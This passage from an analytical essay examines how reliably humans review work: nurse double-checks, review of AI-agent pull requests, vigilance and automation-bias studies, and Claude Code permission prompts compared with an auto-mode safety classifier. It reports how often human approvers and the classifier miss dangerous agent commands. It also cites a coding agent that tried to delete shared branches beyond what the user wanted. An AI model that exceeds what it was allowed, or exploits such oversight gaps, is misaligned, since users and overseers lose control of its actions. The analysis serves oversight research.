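For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs, the double-check was optional. Nurses asked for one 416 times, and these doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so even a primed check may do some good when a nurse asks for it. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often. They may have had a particular doubt, which would direct the second nurse to the step most likely to be wrong. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, and the adjustments can't rule that out.

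Other research is no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies of very uneven quality. Only three were good, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy.

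*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison, which found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. These rates are so far below Sydney's that researchers must have counted errors very differently in the two studies. If the difference is real, double-checking prevents about one error per 1,160 doses. At 6.4 minutes per check, preventing that error would take around 124 hours of nursing time. This could easily be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but is hard to justify for vitamins or skin creams.

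We still don't know how much independent double-checks help, because nurses so rarely do them. Westbrook and colleagues describe a simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The groups were small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

### The steps nurses leave out

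In the observational studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, nurses did between about half and nearly all of the double-checks that policy required. The rate also varied widely between steps of the same check. Alsulami and colleagues watched nurses at a British children's hospital and divided the process into as many as 15 steps. The nurses double-checked 11 of these at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although the hospital expected the second nurse to calculate the dose independently.

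A second opinion seems most valuable for the calculation, since a wrong result can look normal on a label. Checking the calculation probably also takes the most effort. A nurse can glance at a label while talking to a colleague, but has to stop and concentrate to redo the arithmetic.

In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% said interruptions were a barrier to double-checking, 83% blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. In interviews elsewhere, nurses said they deliberately skipped the check when a drug seemed low-risk or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Convenience also mattered. In a small study of 12 newly qualified nurses at an Australian hospital, the nurses double-checked 97% of the drugs that required it while preparing them in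 the medication room, where colleagues were already gathered, but only 80% at the bedside.

Simulations can show whether nurses skipped a check or made it and missed the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. Nurses checked the faulty step but missed the error in 14 cases, and didn't check that step in the other 15. Making them check every step would therefore have given them a chance to catch those 15 errors, though they might have missed many of them too.

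That simulation recreated an emergency, when people have good reason to hurry, but *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) reports similar gaps in an exercise designed to make hospital staff look for hazards. Participants spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven parts of the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other parts.

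### Pull requests from AI agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. On GitHub, which hosts many such projects, the pull request's page shows which lines of code would change, and reviewers can comment, request changes or approve. Someone with permission can then merge the change into the project. They can do this without any review unless the project's settings require one. AI coding agents now write many pull requests.

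Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity). They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the rest, 58.8% had reviews only from AI systems, so people visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of the total.

Even that overstates how much people examined the code. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix something. Duma and colleagues classed both "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and detailed criticism as human review. They tried to separate the two but couldn't do so reliably.

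Whether a pull request got a review seems to have depended more on the project than on whether an AI wrote it. In projects where the data included both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 71.1% of the AI-written ones had a recorded review, compared with 65.5% of the human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each. In the remaining projects, around 74% of the AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, which is why the overall figure is so high.

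People did all of the reviewing for 25% of the reviewed pull requests written by humans, but only 8% of those written by AI. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that when only AI systems reviewed a pull request, they commented on it but never formally approved or rejected it. Projects merged 45% of these pull requests, compared with 68% of pull requests with comments only from people.

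The count is a poor estimate of how much unexamined code ends up in software. Duma and colleagues included pull requests whether or not they were merged, so some of the unreviewed ones may have had no effect. They also treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it.

### More approvals, fewer comments

People who review AI-written code may become less careful as they get used to it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this using 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They sorted the reviews into ten groups by each reviewer's experience. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell by half.

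Reviewers gave approval in 42% of reviews, and most of the other 58% were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. The approval rate also rises when changes need fewer rounds of review, because a pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it. If a pull request gets one round of comments before approval instead of two, its approval rate rises from one in three reviews to one in two.

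The rise is also smaller when Yu and colleagues compare the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. By that measure, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for the rest.

In January 2025, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code. By June, they approved it about 10 percentage points more often. The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations for this change. Reviewers weren't getting easier work, because the typical AI-written pull request did not get smaller. They also weren't becoming more lenient about everything, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during the same months.

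*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, examined the same reviewers' comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these stayed about 17 or 18 words long and were just as likely to mention specific pieces of code or ask for something to be done. This counts somewhat against the idea that the reviewers were skimming, since inattention might be expected to make comments vaguer or more repetitive. It doesn't show how they read the changes they didn't comment on.

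### Fewer changes merged without review

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite trend. The study collected the full history of 2,860 projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, and examined the merged ones. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged AI-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure for human-written ones, which stayed near 14% throughout.

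The projects that merged changes without review seem to have done so selectively. They skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests, 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think that projects were judging by perceived risk. Skipping review makes sense for changes that can do little damage, but I would be more careful with tests. Projects rely on them to catch errors in later changes, and nobody may look for the errors a faulty test misses.

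The next table shows who did the reviewing. It averages each share across projects for the whole period, so its figures for changes without review are higher than those above, which give more weight to large projects.

| People who took part in the review of a merged change | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
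| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on whether we treat the AI agent as an author or a tool, and both definitions are defensible. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of AI-written changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, that person was only checking their own work, and the share for AI-written changes drops to 25.4%.

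Whether the person who runs a coding agent should count as a reviewer of its code depends on what the review is for. People who run an agent didn't write the code, so they may notice its mistakes more easily than their own. But they chose the task and want it finished. If they misunderstood what the project needed, they will probably approve code that repeats the misunderstanding, so a review meant to catch that kind of mistake has to come from someone else.

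The fall in unreviewed changes depends on the looser standard, which counts a change as reviewed if the person who ran the agent commented on it. Agarwal and colleagues found that reviews involving a second person became only modestly more common. Most of the improvement came from changes that previously had no review.

### How both trends can be true

Agarwal and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Yu and colleagues, although Agarwal's group presents the two as opposed. Agarwal's group measured whether a merged change had any human review. Yu's group looked only at reviews that took place, and measured how they ended and how many comments they contained. A project can start reviewing nearly every change while its regular reviewers approve more readily and comment less.

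The studies also cover different periods. Yu's data end in July 2025, when Agarwal's group found that projects were still merging many AI-written changes without review. Most of the later fall happened after that month. The 400 people in Yu's study had all reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, so they were probably more used to AI-written code than the typical reviewer in Agarwal's sample.

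The formula for the share of errors that review stops shows how the two trends would combine. If the share of changes reviewed rises from 50% to 88%, review stops more errors overall unless the detection rate falls by more than about 43%. This assumes that faulty changes are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones, and that people act on what reviewers find. Comments fell by 22%, but nobody knows how that translates into missed errors. It is quite possible that reviewers were catching more errors in total even though each review had become less thorough.

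We also don't know why projects began reviewing more. The agents may have started taking on riskier work, or projects may have learned from bad experiences. Some introduced formal rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, in which 118 had a policy on AI and 74% of those policies required human involvement. The Sydney hospital had a clear policy too, so a rule like this could produce many more recorded reviews without making them more careful.

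### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals, meaning that reviewers looked less carefully after approving many similar changes. They admit they can't rule out that the code got better and the reviewers noticed, because the study had no measure of code quality and the four agents it compared all received updates during 2025.

Their main argument for habituation is that reviewers who approved more also commented less. They reason that people who had simply learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers usually comment when they find a problem or have a question, so better code would lead to fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. Reviewers also tend to write less when they approve a change than when they ask for it to be redone,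 so we would expect approvals and comments to move in opposite directions under either explanation.

They also found that approvals rose with the number of AI-written pull requests a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. This seems to favour habituation over improvements in the agents, since an update to an agent improves its code for everyone at once. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had made 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and date. The pull requests could also have improved with each reviewer's experience if the reviewers often ran the agents themselves, since they would have learned with practice which tasks to delegate and how to describe them.

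The comparison with human-written code has the same weakness. It shows that reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but justified trust would produce the same pattern if AI agents were improving and human programmers weren't.

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers are hard to reconcile with the approval rates from June 2025, but the survey came later and asked different people. It also relied on self-reports, and reviewers may be less careful when busy than they say they are.

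Evidence of what people do in practice is mixed. Rahman and colleagues summarise two studies. In the first, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. This could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more fixing. In the second, an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, so the difficulty of the check seems to have mattered more than the supposed author.

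The approval data fit a mixture of habituation and justified trust, and the mixture probably differs from person to person. I don't think the data favour habituation over justified trust. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many errors remained in the code that reviewers approved. If reviewers were approving more while missing a larger share of the errors, that would point to habituation. If the share they missed stayed the same and there were fewer errors to find, their trust would be justified.

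Even justified trust can cause trouble later, because a reviewer who has sensibly cut back on checking may not notice if an update makes the agent worse or if someone gives it a task it is poorly suited to.

### What nobody can tell from a log

All of these studies of code review rely on what people typed or clicked. An approval without comments may come from someone who spent an hour on the code and found nothing wrong, or from someone who never opened it, and the two look the same on GitHub. Yu's group and Duma's group used the same collection of data, but Yu's group counted such approvals as reviews, while Duma's group treated a pull request with only such an approval as unreviewed.

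Some code is read before there is a pull request on which to record a review. The person running an agent may go through its code and test it on their own computer before opening the pull request, then merge it within minutes. They may also have approved the agent's individual commands as it worked, but those approvals don't appear on the pull request or show that the person read what they approved. Rates of "no review" therefore overstate how much code nobody examined. Because a reviewer can write "lgtm" without reading anything, the share of code recorded as reviewed is also higher than the share somebody examined properly.

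Timing doesn't show how carefully people review AI-written code either. In Yu's data, the median time from opening an AI-written pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time spent waiting in a queue, and the researchers think a backlog is a likelier cause than more careful review. In Agarwal's data, the median time to merge an AI-written change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. Whether 20 minutes is enough for a review depends on the size of the change, since it is plenty for ten lines of code but far too little for a thousand.

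The observers in Sydney stood beside the nurses and heard what one told the other, so they could tell that nearly all of the double-checks were primed, which a signature on a chart would not have shown. But they could see only that a nurse had looked at a label, not whether she had taken it in.

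## Experiments on attention: rare errors, repetition and trust in machines

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by planting errors, as the BMJ researchers did with medical manuscripts. They can then change one condition and see whether people miss more of them. Psychologists have used this method to study three effects that matter for review. People may detect fewer errors as a long watch goes on, they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they tend to accept a wrong answer that a machine has already given.

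Most of these experiments measure the detection rate, because the participants' job is to look. A study that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closer to ordinary approval work, because its testers could approve each request without reading it.

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such sessions to 30 minutes. Rules based on this kind of research still require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

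Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of this decline but only four of people doing their real jobs, and their results conflict. One study of radar operators found a decline and another found none. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes. In Norway, radiologists found 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases of a sitting, but they also raised 19% fewer false alarms.

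Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Between the first case after a break and the 200th, the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The share of cancers the experts found didn't fall, so the recalls they avoided were mostly false alarms. For half of the women, the two experts who read each set of scans worked through the batch in opposite orders. Both still sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so the pattern wasn't caused by differences between the women at the start and end of the batch.

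Readers' control over their pace probably explains much of the difference from Mackworth's result. His clock hand kept moving whether or not observers were paying attention, and they couldn't go back to a jump they had missed. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose mind has drifted can look again. Someone reviewing a document or a pull request can do the same, while someone watching an agent work in real time is closer to Mackworth's observers. The English readers were also experts who could rest when they liked, so these results are weak evidence about how a clerk with a quota would perform.

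### Rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in crowded images, a little like baggage X-rays. People could look at each image for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains people's tendency to miss rare targets partly as a shift in how much evidence they demand before reporting one. When targets are rare, responding to every doubtful shape would produce more false alarms, so people become more reluctant to report a target. They then raise fewer false alarms but miss more real targets. They also give up sooner after a long run of empty images.

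In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key. They ran a similar experiment with 20 people, ten of whom could press another key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But these ten people each saw only 20 of the rare targets, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate prevalence effect.

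Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this at an American hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

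The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, so it can't easily explain why they found more of the cancers. But people may try harder when they know they are being tested, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from rarity. A cleaner experiment is hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

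An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. They had measured readers' overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones, which can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report disease. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted in the way expected from such reluctance, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* more clearly failed to replicate the prevalence effect, finding none even in novices, possibly because its task was easy.

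Other groups do show the effect. Wolfe cites studies of newly trained airport screeners and of the specialists who read cervical cancer tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also mentions drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

Misses may become much more common when a particular kind of target is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals would probably do better, because players in a game have little to lose. However, few experiments with professionals could include enough cases to measure how often they detect items this rare.

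A new explanation partly links the effect of rarity to that of repetition. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. If this explanation is right, rare errors are hard to catch largely because a long run of correct items is boring. But participants judged their own attention after answering, and some who suspected a mistake may have decided that they had been daydreaming.

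### Wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

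| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reject a wrong one. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the comparison can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 cases without one. The difference between the columns therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

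*Automation bias in action*, a British study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did measure unaided performance. It tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with commercial AI software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the software failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. On healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, readers did better with it, correctly giving the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% alone.

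These experienced readers could inspect a flagged spot and dismiss it, but when the software missed a cancer, they had no flag to check. Their eye movements changed surprisingly little. On the cancers the software missed, they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. This suggests that they still examined the images but more readily accepted that nothing was wrong. But these averages could hide a few cases in which readers never looked at the tumour.

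Other results are milder. Six radiologists in Milan first read 200 mammograms independently (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*). When researchers later gave them deliberately wrong advice, the radiologists followed it about a third of the time (AuntMinnieEurope, *Women's Imaging Insider*). Wrong advice is also much rarer in real screening than in these experiments. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes research in which AI support improved radiologists' overall performance. A tool can therefore lead users into particular errors and still be worth having.

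Doctors who use language models seem to have the same weakness. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors offered the flawed advice made the correct first-choice diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors. They also scored 14 percentage points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment.

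Both groups had AI advice, so part of that gap may be due to good advice helping the first group. The trial doesn't show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have with none.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes automation bias as a loss of independence. A second reader helps only by getting some cases right that the first gets wrong, and a doctor who defers to a model repeats its mistakes.

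### Warnings, rewards and training

People seem to miss rare errors even when they know that errors are there and care about finding them. Fleck and Mitroff told their participants that tools would usually be rare, asked them to treat the task like airport security and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. The participants who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. The radiologists in the hospital study thought they were reading real patients' scans, and missed almost the same share.

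*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to weaken the effect of rarity, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also led to more false alarms. The improvement is part of the case for planting fake threats in real work.

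Automation bias also persists after training. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. But they didn't know whether the advice they received contained planted errors, and people can know that a model is sometimes wrong without expecting an error in the next case. Of the three effects, the decline over a long watch shrinks the most among motivated professionals, at least when they control their own pace.

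### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs many commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, instead looks at what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, then allows or blocks the action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

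The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the same commands looked harmless to both. They therefore did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful. If people like these testers had then reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Amoei and colleagues warn about this overlap of errors, although here the testers and the classifier were not copying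 each other.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, some of the drop could be due to people who click quickly reaching more of the later prompts, rather than to repetition.

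The vendor recorded only approvals, so the 13.6% combines the check rate with the detection rate. The fall during a session suggests that testers read less as they went on, because people are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command looks like within an hour or two. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and fatigue from that session can't explain most of those approvals.

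### How much the tester study shows

Testers had little reason to protect the files they were working on, because they could reasonably assume that a study environment contained nothing valuable. Some may even have understood the command and approved it for that reason. A programmer who could lose a week of their own work has much more at stake. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make 13.6% too high. It is hard to say which influence was larger, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often programmers stop dangerous commands in their own projects.

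Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade any harm in them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were people's own projects, which answers part of the objection. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode led to harm across all sessions.

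Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team customers. An outside vendor counted the approvals, and deciding whether someone clicked "approve" takes little judgment. The choice of commands matters more, because a classifier designed to catch certain kinds of danger will do well on a test made up of those kinds.

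An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable figure. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people do read at least some prompts.

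The earlier post also reports how often the classifier blocks harmless actions, which the tester study does not. This matters because a reviewer who refused everything would stop every dangerous command but be useless. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where important infrastructure is at risk, and Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have got through. Both cautions are fair, but the testers' results suggest that people often don't review actions carefully when prompted for permission.

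The case against permission prompts therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if programmers on their own projects stopped dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would stop 54% of them, which is still well below the classifier's rate on either set.

### Why people read plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. An approval rate can't show whether people are reading the prompts unless we also know how many requests deserved a refusal. If 2 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.8%. Users refuse 30 in 1,000, so most of their refusals would have to be for some other reason, such as a command that is harmless but unhelpful.

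The earlier post reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals have since fallen from 7% to 3%. As with approvals of AI-written code, this could mean that people are checking less carefully or that the requests have improved.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They must have paid some attention to most of the plans they rejected, since people who don't read usually click "yes". Users refuse only 3% of prompts, which gives a much weaker lower limit on how many prompts they read. But plans also give people more to object to, because a plan can be safe and competent and still not be what the user wanted. Some of the difference in rejection rates would therefore remain even if people read every prompt as closely as every plan.

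The decision rule for a single reviewer suggests why plans get more attention. Users often benefit from changing a plan, because a misunderstanding at the start can waste hours of work. They also read the plan before the agent starts, when they aren't yet trying to finish something else. A permission prompt interrupts them partway through and usually concerns a technical step whose danger, if any, takes some expertise to see. Refusing it delays work they already want done. People seem more likely to read a request when it is infrequent and their answer will shape the result, although the usage data don't separate these reasons.

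Reading the plan can also make people less inclined to read what follows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves effort if the agent keeps to the plan, but some of the worst commands depart from it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user could have carefully read and approved a plan to "clean up old branches" without expecting this.

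Many actions never produce a prompt. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. These users have decided that the protection isn't worth the interruptions. As a result, people read a smaller share of commands than one would estimate from the figures for prompts alone.

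### Two dangerous commands in a thousand

Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 approvals in one long session, and two of the commands, at random positions, are dangerous. Based on the tool-search experiment, a reviewer who reads every prompt might catch 93% of dangerous commands if they were common and 70% if they were rare. Rarity alone would then lower the chance of stopping both from 86% to 49%.

The next estimate assumes that repetition also reduces reading. After 50 prompts, the testers' refusal rate was 29% (5/17) of its early level. If the reviewer reads all of the first 50 prompts and 29% of the other 950, they read 33% overall. At the 70% detection rate, they have a 23% chance of stopping each danger. The next table compares this reviewer with the classifier and with a reviewer who refuses dangerous commands at the testers' actual rates.

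| Reviewer | Chance of stopping each danger | Chance of stopping both | Chance that both get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, dangers common | 93% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Reads everything, dangers rare | 70% | 49% | 9% |
| Reads less after 50 prompts, dangers rare | 23% | 5% | 59% |
| Refuses at the testers' rates | 5.6% | 0.3% | 89% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 79% | 1.2% |

The third row combines results from two very different tasks, so it illustrates how the effects multiply and doesn't predict what a real reviewer would do. The testers' rates in the fourth row already include the effect of rarity, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. All five rows assume that stopping one danger doesn't make the reviewer more alert to the other, though in practice it probably would. A reviewer who misses the first danger gets no such warning about the second.

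Splitting the work into 20 sessions of 50 prompts would help if people started each session fresh. If they caught dangers at the testers' early rate of 17%, the chance of missing both would fall from 89% to 69%. The real improvement might be smaller, because the English mammogram readers only partly returned to their earlier habits after a short break.

Reading everything would take a lot of time too. At 10 seconds a prompt, 1,000 prompts take about 2 hours and 47 minutes. If two of them are dangerous, a reviewer who detects 70% of rare dangers would stop 1.4 on average, which is about two hours of reading for each danger stopped. That time is well spent if the command would have wiped a company's production database, but not if it would have deleted a file that takes five minutes to restore.

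## Raters and users of AI answers: time, pay and the cost of checking

Developers train models on ratings, so a rater who approves an answer without checking it can affect everyone who uses the next version of the model, whereas a programmer who approves a command without reading it mostly risks harming their own work. Raters compare answers, score them, or write the standards others use to score them. Large AI companies often hire them through contractors, and much of what is known about their working conditions comes from leaked documents and workers' accounts.

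### Three minutes an answer

In 2023, people rating answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one kind of task, they received a question, Bard's response and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned in a document that such answers may often misrepresent the evidence or add things that aren't in it. But for some answers, the guidelines told raters to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

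Raters who followed that instruction skipped thorough checks because their employer had decided they should, not because they were careless. That decision can be sensible if other people verify the facts, or if the rating is meant to measure only clarity and tone. It causes trouble if the developer treats a high rating as evidence that the answer is true.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether single claims were true with ten relevant Wikipedia passages already in front of them. They took 2.53 minutes per claim on average and were right 73% of the time. The claims were unusually hard because other people had written them to fool readers. At that speed, a Bard rater with three minutes could have checked one hard claim in an answer that might contain several.

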